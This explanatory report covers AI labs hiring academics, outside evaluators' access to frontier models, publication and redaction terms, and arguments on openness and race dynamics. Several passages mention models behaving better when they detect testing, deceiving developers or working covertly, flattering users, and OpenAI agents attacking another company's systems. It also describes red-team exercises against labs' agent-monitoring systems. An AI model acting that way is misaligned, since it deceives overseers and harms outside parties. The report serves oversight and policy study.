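Allan Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Oxford. He is now director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind and a visiting fellow of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. DeepMind can ask him how outside researchers will see its plans, since he built a team of them. The centre, in turn, has to study a company where its founder holds a senior post.

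By 2026, companies were hiring from a wider range of subjects. According to Observer's *The Philosophers Shaping Today’s Most Powerful A.I. at Top Firms* (2026), Google DeepMind recruited the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin to work on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for AGI. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher who used to teach at Oxford, leads DeepMind's work on AI and morality. The philosophers Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith work on the character of Anthropic's model, Claude.

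AI companies went on to hire economists too. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Google hired Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, while Anthropic hired Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. In July the Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won the most prestigious award in his subject and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. The Atlantic counted more than 80 current and former professors at four AI companies, according to TuttoTech's *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026), and observers think the true number is higher. Universities have cancelled some courses because nobody was left to teach them.

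Pay is an obvious reason for academics to move to AI companies. In the United States, median salaries for professors of philosophy, political science and economics range from $80,000 to $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026) puts pay at AI labs at $300,000 or more for fairly junior posts and up to $925,000 for senior researchers. The $925,000 figure includes all compensation and comes from a salary-tracking website, so it is not a typical wage.

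Access to data and computing power may matter as much as money. When the Berkeley professor Anca Dragan joined DeepMind, she said she needed the data, computing power and budget that safety research on the most advanced models requires, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). Company grants are supposed to relieve this shortage, but a researcher who finds a grant insufficient can get these resources by taking a job at a company.

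Many of the recruits are on leave from their universities, including Imas, Jones, Korinek and Tsimerman, as Tiku notes, and Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, who has a post at Duke. They could return with knowledge that no outsider has. Past experience suggests that many will stay at the companies. According to 爱范儿, about 70 per cent of American AI researchers who moved to companies were still there five years later. However, those researchers had changed jobs, and professors with a guaranteed post to return to may behave differently.

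### Measuring the loss to public research

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links researchers' publications to US Census Bureau records of jobs and earnings, which makes it possible to follow 42,000 AI researchers even after they stopped publishing. The share working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. Between 2001 and 2021, the annual earnings needed to be among the best-paid 1 per cent in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million, after adjusting for inflation. For academics, the threshold rose from $301,000 to $392,000.

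Researchers who left academia for good wrote 65 per cent fewer papers a year on average, and their patents rose by 530 per cent. Patents are also public, but a patent protects an invention and has little room to describe what might go wrong with it. If the same drop applied to people who study AI's dangers, much of what they learned would stop reaching outsiders.

The study's finding may not apply to safety researchers, though, because it covers AI researchers in general, most of whom do not work on safety. TuttoTech notes that what companies still publish tends to be about safety rather than what their most advanced models can do, so a safety researcher may lose less by moving than a specialist in model design. The data also end before ChatGPT appeared, and the growth in moves came mostly from young researchers joining firms at least 20 years old, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic. The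 study defines "industry" as any employer outside higher education, so it would include someone who left a university for a non-profit safety group.

Some academics earn money elsewhere without leaving their university. Akcigit and colleagues found that a growing share of AI academics' income comes from second jobs. The true share is larger, because the study's records omit most consulting contracts. A count of departures therefore misses some academics who have a financial reason to stay on good terms with a company.

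Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared researchers whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar researchers whose papers it had rejected. Having one paper accepted raised the chance of moving to a top firm within the next one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. They estimate that moves to top firms reduce the number of public papers by about 1,000 a year in AI and 2,000 in other parts of computer science. Open publication thus helps companies find the researchers they want, who then publish less.

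### Expertise inside, fewer critics outside

The hopeful view is that these moves bring experts into the companies that make the decisions. A philosopher who thinks a chatbot should not pretend to have feelings can publish that argument from Oxford, or can join Anthropic and help write the instructions that shape the chatbot. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney who once taught Shevlin, told Observer that the companies were hiring "people who probe the issues" and not just publicists. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who joined OpenAI in June, argues that decisions hidden inside companies will matter more to the future of AI than most people realise. If he is right, experts who stay outside may spend years criticising choices without knowing how the companies made them.

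Universities had also left some of this work undone. Hindustan Times' *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* describes most academic economists as oddly uninterested in AI. Two months into the covid-19 pandemic, close to a third of working papers from America's National Bureau of Economic Research were related to covid-19, but the share on AI has grown slowly since ChatGPT's launch. A company that hires an economist to study AI and jobs may be paying for research that would otherwise not be done.

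Others worry about who will be left to disagree with AI companies as academics join them. Transformer compares these moves to the revolving door between regulators and the industries they oversee, where the hope of a future job can make a regulator more lenient. It concedes that academics have bad incentives of their own and that AI company staff are, for now, surprisingly free to criticise their employers, but it still expects some subjects to be off limits to those staff.

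Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier, two academics who turned down jobs at AI companies, worry more about knowledge of the newest systems building up inside the companies than about researchers' loyalty. Frazier (2026) points out in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, an essay with Chandar, that lab staff work with models months ahead of anything the public can use. Society may therefore lose the expertise it needs to govern these systems. Early access also makes the jobs attractive, and they become harder to turn down as more colleagues leave.

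The effect on academics who stay could be larger than the number of departures suggests. Stephen Casper, now at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that most people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of a future working for Anthropic. Someone with that in mind might choose a slightly less controversial topic, or cut a harsh sentence from a paper, without any company asking. Casper has publicly ruled out working for a Big Tech company, which is one way to remove doubt about whether job prospects influence his work.

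Companies may also hold back what their recruits write. Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers would not let them publish. He named no companies, so nobody can check his account. But he chairs a political fund that Anthropic and employees of leading AI firms support, and has no obvious motive for making the industry look bad.

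The hopeful view is harder to test. Economists can count missing papers, but if a philosopher talks a product team out of a bad idea in a meeting, outsiders will probably never hear of it. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, has said he hopes the companies do not want economists merely to promote their views, according to Exame. An economist at one of these companies could dispel that suspicion by publishing findings that embarrassed the employer. Jack Clark of Anthropic says the company's research produces better data for the world even when the findings are bad news for AI. The economists Anthropic hired in 2026 have had little time to show whether he is right.

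### How researchers see one another

Staff can carry ideas between companies and universities only if each side takes the other's work seriously. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them, mainly about why the field so rarely studies real people. Several interviewees distrusted research from companies. A policy manager at a non-profit said that the labs had business reasons to make their models look robust, and that people believed them too readily because the labs supposedly had the best scientists. Others doubted that company research was rigorous or neutral, but envied the companies' data on how people use AI.

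The distrust is mutual. A doctoral student said people in AI safety were probably prejudiced against traditional academia because they think much of the good research has come from elsewhere. But only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry, while 14 worked in universities. The study therefore offers decent evidence of how academics see companies, but very little of how companies see academics.

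Bo and colleagues also found a practical reason for companies and non-profits to work with universities. They often lack the formal ethics review that universities require before anyone experiments on people. The non-profit manager paid for student fellowships so that the studies took place inside a university. Company and non-profit fellowships in AI safety have trained many junior researchers, but they mostly teach technical methods. Bo and colleagues would like them to add places for research on people, which would cost more. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI.

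Researchers' fields may divide them more than their employers do. In the survey, technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than those who study society or governance. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2026), found a similar separation in published papers. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half on AI safety, and used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. Kasirzadeh is among the philosophers who joined Google DeepMind in 2026, and the paper lists her both there and at Carnegie Mellon University.

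They classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 mentioned the other field's concerns without seriously addressing them, 59 tried to connect the two fields, and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

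Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe being "disengaged" as deliberately refusing to engage, but their scores show only that a paper did not engage. Somebody who has found a bug in a training method may have no reason to discuss racial bias. When the two researchers checked a sample of the scores by hand, they agreed only moderately at first, and substantially after reading the model's reasons and revising some of their own judgements. The percentages are therefore approximate, but the gap is far too wide for scoring errors to explain.

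AI safety and AI ethics share more problems than their citations suggest. Both study models that nobody can explain, flawed benchmarks and weak governance, and they come closest on whose values a system should follow. They are furthest apart on technical robustness. About a fifth of the disengaged papers deal with making models hard to trick or break, but none of the 59 connecting papers do.

Problems that involve both safety and ethics may be harder to anticipate when the two fields work separately. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, among the concerns of safety research, and emotional over-reliance on AI among those of ethics research. A chatbot that flatters lonely people could raise both concerns. A safety researcher might measure the flattery without ever meeting the users, while an ethicist might interview the users without knowing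 that a change in training had made the flattery worse.

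## Access to models and the right to publish

For a safety researcher and an ethicist jointly studying a chatbot that flatters its users, the first obstacle would probably be the company that makes it. The company decides how much of the model they can examine, and the terms they accept for access may limit what they can publish.

### What each level of access can show

Anyone can test the public product by talking to it. The two researchers could show the chatbot bad poems and see whether it praises them. They would learn whether the version people use flatters its users, which they could not learn for certain from the company's own report. But they can't see the hidden instructions the company gives the chatbot, and the company may change the model during their study.

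An application programming interface (API) lets researchers' own software send requests to the model. For example, they could submit 10,000 poems twice, the second time with an added line saying the user is lonely, and measure how much more often the model flatters lonely people. Nobody could run enough trials by hand to detect a small difference. Companies charge for each request, but OpenAI and Anthropic give free credits to researchers whose applications they accept. The credits allow more tests of this kind but don't give researchers any more information about the model itself.

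Some companies also let outsiders fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. A business might want to train the chatbot on the conversations its customers enjoyed most. The researchers could do the same to find out whether the flattery gets worse, which they could not learn by questioning the original model.

Outsiders who can't fine-tune a model can also underestimate what it could do if misused. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested early versions for dangerous abilities. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces a statement that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the released model. ARC's testing team later became METR, a separate non-profit that now evaluates models for several companies. OpenAI has since had a wider range of outside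 groups test its models before release.

Researchers with access to a model's weights, or to its activations (the numbers it computes while handling a particular text), can look for the reason behind an answer. A chatbot that praises a bad poem may have misjudged it, or may have registered that it was bad and praised it anyway. The chatbot's words could be identical in both cases. Researchers might be able to tell the cases apart using evidence from inside the model, though this is often hard to interpret.

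The same difficulty affects safety tests, because a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates models for companies, warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify claims that a model will stay under control. Academics can freely study the internals of open-weight models, but the leading companies keep the weights of their best models private, and findings from open models may not apply to them.

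An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access similar to an employee's, including to internal documents, training records and staff. Unlike someone who has only a copy of the weights, the evaluator could find out which change in training made the chatbot more flattering and whether anybody at the company objected before its release.

Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this access. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model, for instance on whether the company monitors every use of the model by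 its own staff.

In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with an employee of Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. A university team with the model weights but no access to the companies' internal systems could not have found them.

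Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, and they propose a common scheme for describing what an evaluator received. The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident shows why this is useful, because describing the investigators' access as "employee-like" would leave out the limits they worked under. OpenAI and the investigators first planned on two days, which became six over three visits. According to Reuters, a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the investigators had pointed out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human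 researcher's.

### When access ends

Researchers who do not hold a model's weights can also lose access to it without warning, as happened to scientists who relied on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 during the US government's freeze in June 2026. Groups studying Fable 5 itself had no substitute, while those using it to write code or analyse data could switch to a rival's model, though they would have to check that it did the work equally well.

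If a company cuts off access to a model during a study and later restores it with different safeguards, the researchers cannot safely combine results from before and after the break. Other scientists cannot repeat an experiment on a model that is no longer available, so an error in the paper may never be found.

Government testers have had the same problem. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American companies from giving the UK AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The institute's access therefore depended on the US government as well as on the companies.

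### Terms of service and the 2024 letter

The terms of service that every account holder accepts usually forbid bypassing safeguards or producing harmful material, which a safety researcher may need to do to test the safeguards. The company can close the account of a researcher who breaks these terms, and the researcher may also worry about a lawsuit.

In 2024 more than 200 researchers, including Percy Liang of Stanford and the AI ethics researcher Deb Raji, signed an open letter asking companies for a safe harbour, meaning protection for people who test models in good faith. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* explains that they wanted both legal and technical protection. Technical protection matters because a company can stop a study by closing the researcher's account, even if nobody sues.

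The signatories believed that companies were applying reasonable rules against misuse too broadly, and that this had a "chilling effect" on research. They also wanted a direct way to report flaws. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance told ReadWrite that people did find problems, but could only have an impact by embarrassing a company in public.

Criminals could abuse a safe harbour by calling themselves researchers, and a company can't easily tell a test from an attack while it is happening. It could register researchers in advance, but then it would again be choosing its own critics.

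There is little sign that the industry as a whole granted the request, though individual companies may have relaxed their own rules in the meantime. In September 2026, more than two years later, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) still called for protection from retaliatory lawsuits, this time for evaluators whom the companies had invited in. It also called for broader access for independent researchers.

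### Contracts with researchers

Researchers who want more access than the public gets usually have to sign a contract. A confidentiality clause stops them from revealing what the company tells them. A right to comment lets the company read a draft and suggest changes, which the researchers can ignore. A right to delay lets it hold up the paper, and a right to redact lets it remove passages. If the contract requires the company's approval, the company can block publication.

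Under a typical university research agreement, a sponsor gets a month or two to read a draft. It can ask the researchers to remove confidential information it supplied and to wait a few more months while it applies for a patent. These periods vary, but once they end the university can publish, whether or not the sponsor likes the results.

The evaluator contract that Reuters described in October 2026 is stricter than university sponsorship terms, which let a sponsor delay a paper only for a limited time. The contract can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and Reuters reported no end date for that restriction.

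Agreements for joint research and for model evaluation both protect confidential information, but their effect on publication depends on where the evidence comes from. In a joint project on language processing, the researchers produce most of the results themselves, so a confidentiality clause could remove a paragraph from their paper. An evaluator gets nearly everything from the company, including the model, the transcripts and the staff's explanations, so the same clause could remove most of the evidence from the evaluator's report.

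### Promises of editorial independence

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed outside evaluators in his company and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

On 18 September Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has reasons to want the technology to look safe, though a missed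 danger would damage its reputation.

The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on the same day. The signatories wanted evaluators to control their own reports and to have no other significant business with the company. They also wanted each company to embed several organisations with different expertise and give them the same access as its highly privileged employees. They accepted only temporary redactions to protect a few critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. More than 200 researchers had signed by mid-October.

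OpenAI followed with its own principles on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these include giving the company time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit as soon as it is public. It needs a deadline, though, because nobody yet knows how to fix some of the problems assessors look for, such as models that deceive their developers.

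The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI executives signed at the end of September, has independent evaluation as one of its four measures. The accord is one page long and does not cover how the evaluations should work.

In the week of 12 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought far more control than their public statements implied. Two people familiar with the talks said that as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

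The sources were anonymous, but the companies' replies support part of their account. Both companies wanted some control over what evaluators published, and the disagreement was mostly about how much. Anthropic said that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text, only to redact confidential information, as was its standard practice, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

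OpenAI also fired three employees that month, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Balesni also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to third parties. Staff who are afraid will tell evaluators less, even if the evaluators' contract gives them broad access.

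On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter, separate from the 2024 letter on safe harbours and the September 2026 letter on embedded evaluators. Geoffrey Hinton signed both 2026 letters. The October signatories were mainly concerned with containment, and wanted developers to keep advanced models cut off from outside networks at first. They also called for an international body to set standards, keep a register of serious security incidents, and eventually make the register public. Researchers could learn a good deal from such a register without negotiating with each company.

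### Anthropic's tiers and OpenAI's pilots

Anthropic published its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits, and METR promised that its report would openly describe the limits of its work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

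Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. Starting cautiously with a new partner is reasonable, but it gives SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic until the company decides.

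OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models. Of the four, Transluce gave the fullest account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It is not accepting payment, and its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's own tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI turns down.

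| Arrangement | Can the researchers publish without approval? | What the company can keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Typical university research agreement | Yes, after a limited delay | Confidential information it supplied |
| Evaluator contract seen by Reuters | Not if the report contains confidential information | Any confidential information |
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | No | The whole report |
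| Anthropic, middle tier | Yes | Redacted passages, which evaluators can challenge in public |
| Anthropic, highest tier (METR) | Yes | Narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Yes | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Yes | Confidential information, and statements by staff that OpenAI will not confirm and Apollo cannot establish independently |

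The condition on staff statements is unusual. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a safety test was badly designed, Apollo can publish that only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has its own proof. This protects OpenAI from gossip and honest misunderstandings, but it also makes it harder to publish information that only employees have. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limited Apollo's conclusions.

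Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise of employee-like access. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

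Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. He also doubts that Goodfire's project is an outside assessment, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. On the evidence so far, METR's terms at Anthropic are considerably closer to what both companies promised in September. METR has since published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, but such reviews began long before the new terms, so they are a poor test of those terms.

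### What reaches university researchers

None of these contracts covers an ordinary university researcher. The companies chose specialist evaluators and Faculty, which is part of a large consultancy. An academic can read what these organisations publish, and may be able to advise them or join them for a time. Otherwise she has to rely on the terms of service, perhaps some API credits, and whatever research agreement her university can negotiate.

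The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI may help a little. Companies whose models could pose systemic risks should give external evaluators free access for testing under the code, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). A university team could conceivably qualify. But as Charnock and colleagues note, the code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so a company could offer much less than the team needs.

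Many academics support embedded evaluation even though they would remain outside the companies. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter include staff of MIT, Cambridge and Oxford, the three universities Hassabis named in 2015, all signing in a personal capacity. They explicitly wanted embedding to complement wider access for independent researchers, not replace it. The danger is that a company could use its six evaluators as a reason to refuse academics who ask for more access.

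Academics who study the public product see much less than METR does, but if they stay within the terms of service, they can publish everything they see without submitting a draft to the company or accepting redactions. They can include the exact questions they asked, so that anyone else can try them.

### Trade secrets as evidence

Companies defend their control over publication mainly by citing trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private: malicious actors could use it, and some of it, such as details of training and compute, is commercially sensitive. Both can be good reasons. Exact instructions for defeating a safeguard would help criminals, and publishing the details of a new training method could let a rival copy years of expensive work without making anyone safer.

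Leaks are also a realistic concern. An evaluator that works with several competing companies would be an attractive target for thieves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of METR's staff. Attackers still stole one of its API keys in 2026, though only for public models, and later probed its public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

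The defence is much weaker when the secret is also the evidence of risk. One of the claims Apollo will check is that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to work covertly against the company. Apollo must therefore examine training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training, which a rival would also like to see. OpenAI has agreed to show Apollo relevant material, but it may then ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, though not merely because the finding is unfavourable. Readers would then have to trust Apollo's conclusion without seeing that evidence.

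That is still better than trusting OpenAI alone, but it falls short of what scientists normally expect. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible by default, so that readers can judge the quality of an evaluation and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible.

Transluce's agreement has the clearest example of an overly broad restriction. Transluce cannot publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, even results that would reveal nothing about how the models work. Apollo thinks some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise during internal use, often long before release, so results on these models are among the most likely to provide an early warning. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings and could act on them,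 but staff at other companies, which may be building similar models, will not be able to learn from them.

In the few cases where evaluators have described their redactions, the cuts seem to have done little damage. Sato, who works at METR, listed what it had removed from its 2025 report on GPT-5: some details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He said none of this affected the conclusions. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic let the reviewers see five passages that it had cut from its public report, and METR tried to mark where its conclusions relied on private evidence. Outsiders cannot check the evaluators' judgements without seeing the missing text.

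Editing can also soften a report without removing any secrets. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators in after future incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. Their candour is admirable, and they may have been right to weigh that risk. A guarantee of editorial independence would not have removed the pressure, because OpenAI could still have declined to invite them back.

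An outside arbiter would help with disputed redactions. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, which is independent of management but belongs to OpenAI's parent foundation. METR can publicly disagree with an Anthropic redaction. Neither can ask anyone outside the company to read the passage and order its release.

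## Arguments for and against open publication

An arbiter who could order a company to release a redacted passage would first have to decide whether releasing it would make anyone safer. That depends on what the passage contains and who will use it. Scientists tend to assume that release helps, since people can correct and build on what they can read, but a paper on AI can also help a fraudster or a careless rival.

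### Why publish

A company may wrongly believe its model is safe, and its own staff may be slow to notice the mistake. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) suggests that outsiders can contribute more to safety than to performance. Developers who overrate a model's programming ability soon find out because the code does not run, but they may overrate its honesty for years without being corrected.

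Bostrom offers this as speculation. He also speculates that outside researchers may be more willing to do safety work, because everyone benefits from safer AI and a company that pays for it captures only part of the benefit. He acknowledges that an exceptionally conscientious group could lose its focus by letting others in, but adds that most groups will think they are exceptional.

Publication also brings safety methods to companies that would never have developed them. Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruptions, for example, is available to any engineer who trains a robot.

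People outside AI need advance warning too. A bank that knows criminals will soon be able to copy a customer's voice can change its telephone checks before the fraudulent calls begin. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, also mention that openness gives outsiders some view of the projects a company is running, which they need to hold it to account.

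### Why hold back

One objection is that openness speeds up AI development. If a company publishes a better training method, its competitors will use it, and the world may have less time to prepare for powerful AI. Bostrom thinks safety research could also fall behind the rest of the field, because it is already fairly open and so has less to gain from further openness.

He does not give speed much weight, though. He expects a little more openness to change the pace only modestly, and faster progress would also bring benefits sooner to people now alive. Openness required by law or custom might even slow companies down, since they would have less reason to invest in discoveries they could not keep to themselves.

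A more direct worry is that open publication can help attackers. Someone who could never have invented a technique may be able to follow a paper that describes it, and would find it even easier to run published code. An information hazard is a danger that comes from spreading true information. Instructions for an attack can be one, and so can the news that a technique works, because others then learn that it is worth the effort.

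The last objection is that open publication could make races between AI developers closer. A developer with a long lead has time to stop and test, but it may feel that it no longer does once rivals have read its best ideas. Bostrom gives this objection the most weight.

### Bostrom's verdicts

Bostrom wrote the paper at the Future of Humanity Institute. The people he thanks for comments and discussion include DeepMind's three co-founders, Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, so the leaders of the company that had praised openness in 2015 had early access to the arguments against some forms of it.

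He thinks almost any increase in openness is desirable in the near term. Algorithms and software cost next to nothing to copy, so publishing them lets more people use them. He says military uses and surveillance are concerns to monitor, but expects the benefits to outweigh them.

In "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development", Nick Bostrom judges the long-term effects of openness by how it would affect two problems. The first is the control problem, which is roughly the problem of alignment. The second is the political problem of ensuring that whoever gains power from advanced AI uses it for the common good.

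| What the company is open about | Near term | Long term | Main reason for the long-term verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good | Risky close to advanced AI | Rivals draw level, so the leader cannot afford to pause |
| Data | Good, if it protects privacy | Much like science and code | Many data sets suit one product and matter little to research |
| Safety techniques | Good | Good | Outsiders can use and improve them |
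| Capabilities and forecasts | Good | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals, plans and governance | Good | Good | Rivals who expect to share the benefits have less reason to cut corners |

His argument about science and code depends on the final stage of development. Suppose an essential safeguard can only be built once the rest of the system is finished, and building it takes six months. A developer with a two-year lead can take that time, but one with a two-month lead would have to give up its lead, perhaps to a less careful team. The same applies if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the lead. A larger group is more likely to include a developer that will go ahead without safeguards.

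Openness is politically attractive because it makes it harder for one company to keep the benefits of AI for itself. Bostrom shows that it can also help a very small group to win. In his simplified example, building a system requires several key ideas, which arrive at random. If a lone researcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding any one idea in a given period, ten such researchers working together have about a 65 per cent chance. If the system needs three ideas and nobody publishes, the team is about 280 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all three. If others have published two of the ideas, the team is less than seven times as likely to find the third. Readers who fear large companies may welcome this smaller advantage, but a lone inventor answers to even fewer people than a large company does.

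Some advocates of openness hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Bostrom doubts this because developers who start from the same published code may produce systems with the same flaw, and systems that restrain one another would not necessarily protect people.

His verdict on science and code could be milder if advanced AI is far off, because today's papers will have spread everywhere by the final stage whatever anyone decides. A company could then publish early and stop later, but nobody could rely on its openness as a promise to share the benefits. Hassabis now expects AGI within a few years, and if he is right, the period in which companies could publish with little risk may be almost over.

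Bostrom calls all of this tentative. He argues from incentives, without measurements, and much of the argument depends on the claim that a narrow lead makes developers careless.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model that claim mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so any increase in safety sets a team back by the same amount. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

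A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose two teams both know that the leader is more capable by Δ. The leader chooses a safety level s, and the other team has to decide whether to overtake.

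1. If the laggard lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s.
2. To overtake, it must reduce its own safety below s − Δ, so it can expect slightly less than s − Δ.
3. Overtaking therefore pays only if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can take precautions up to Δ/e and stay in front. If it takes more, the laggard gains by cutting its own safety to overtake, and the leader has to respond. Both keep cutting until the leader is back at Δ/e. The leader's safety level is therefore s = Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the same reason, which is that at that level winning no longer compensates the second team for the extra risk.

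Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) also derive this formula in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, as a special case of a more general model. When the cap does not apply, they give the laggard's level of safety as (1 − e)Δ/e. This equals s − Δ, which puts the laggard exactly at the point of overtaking the leader.

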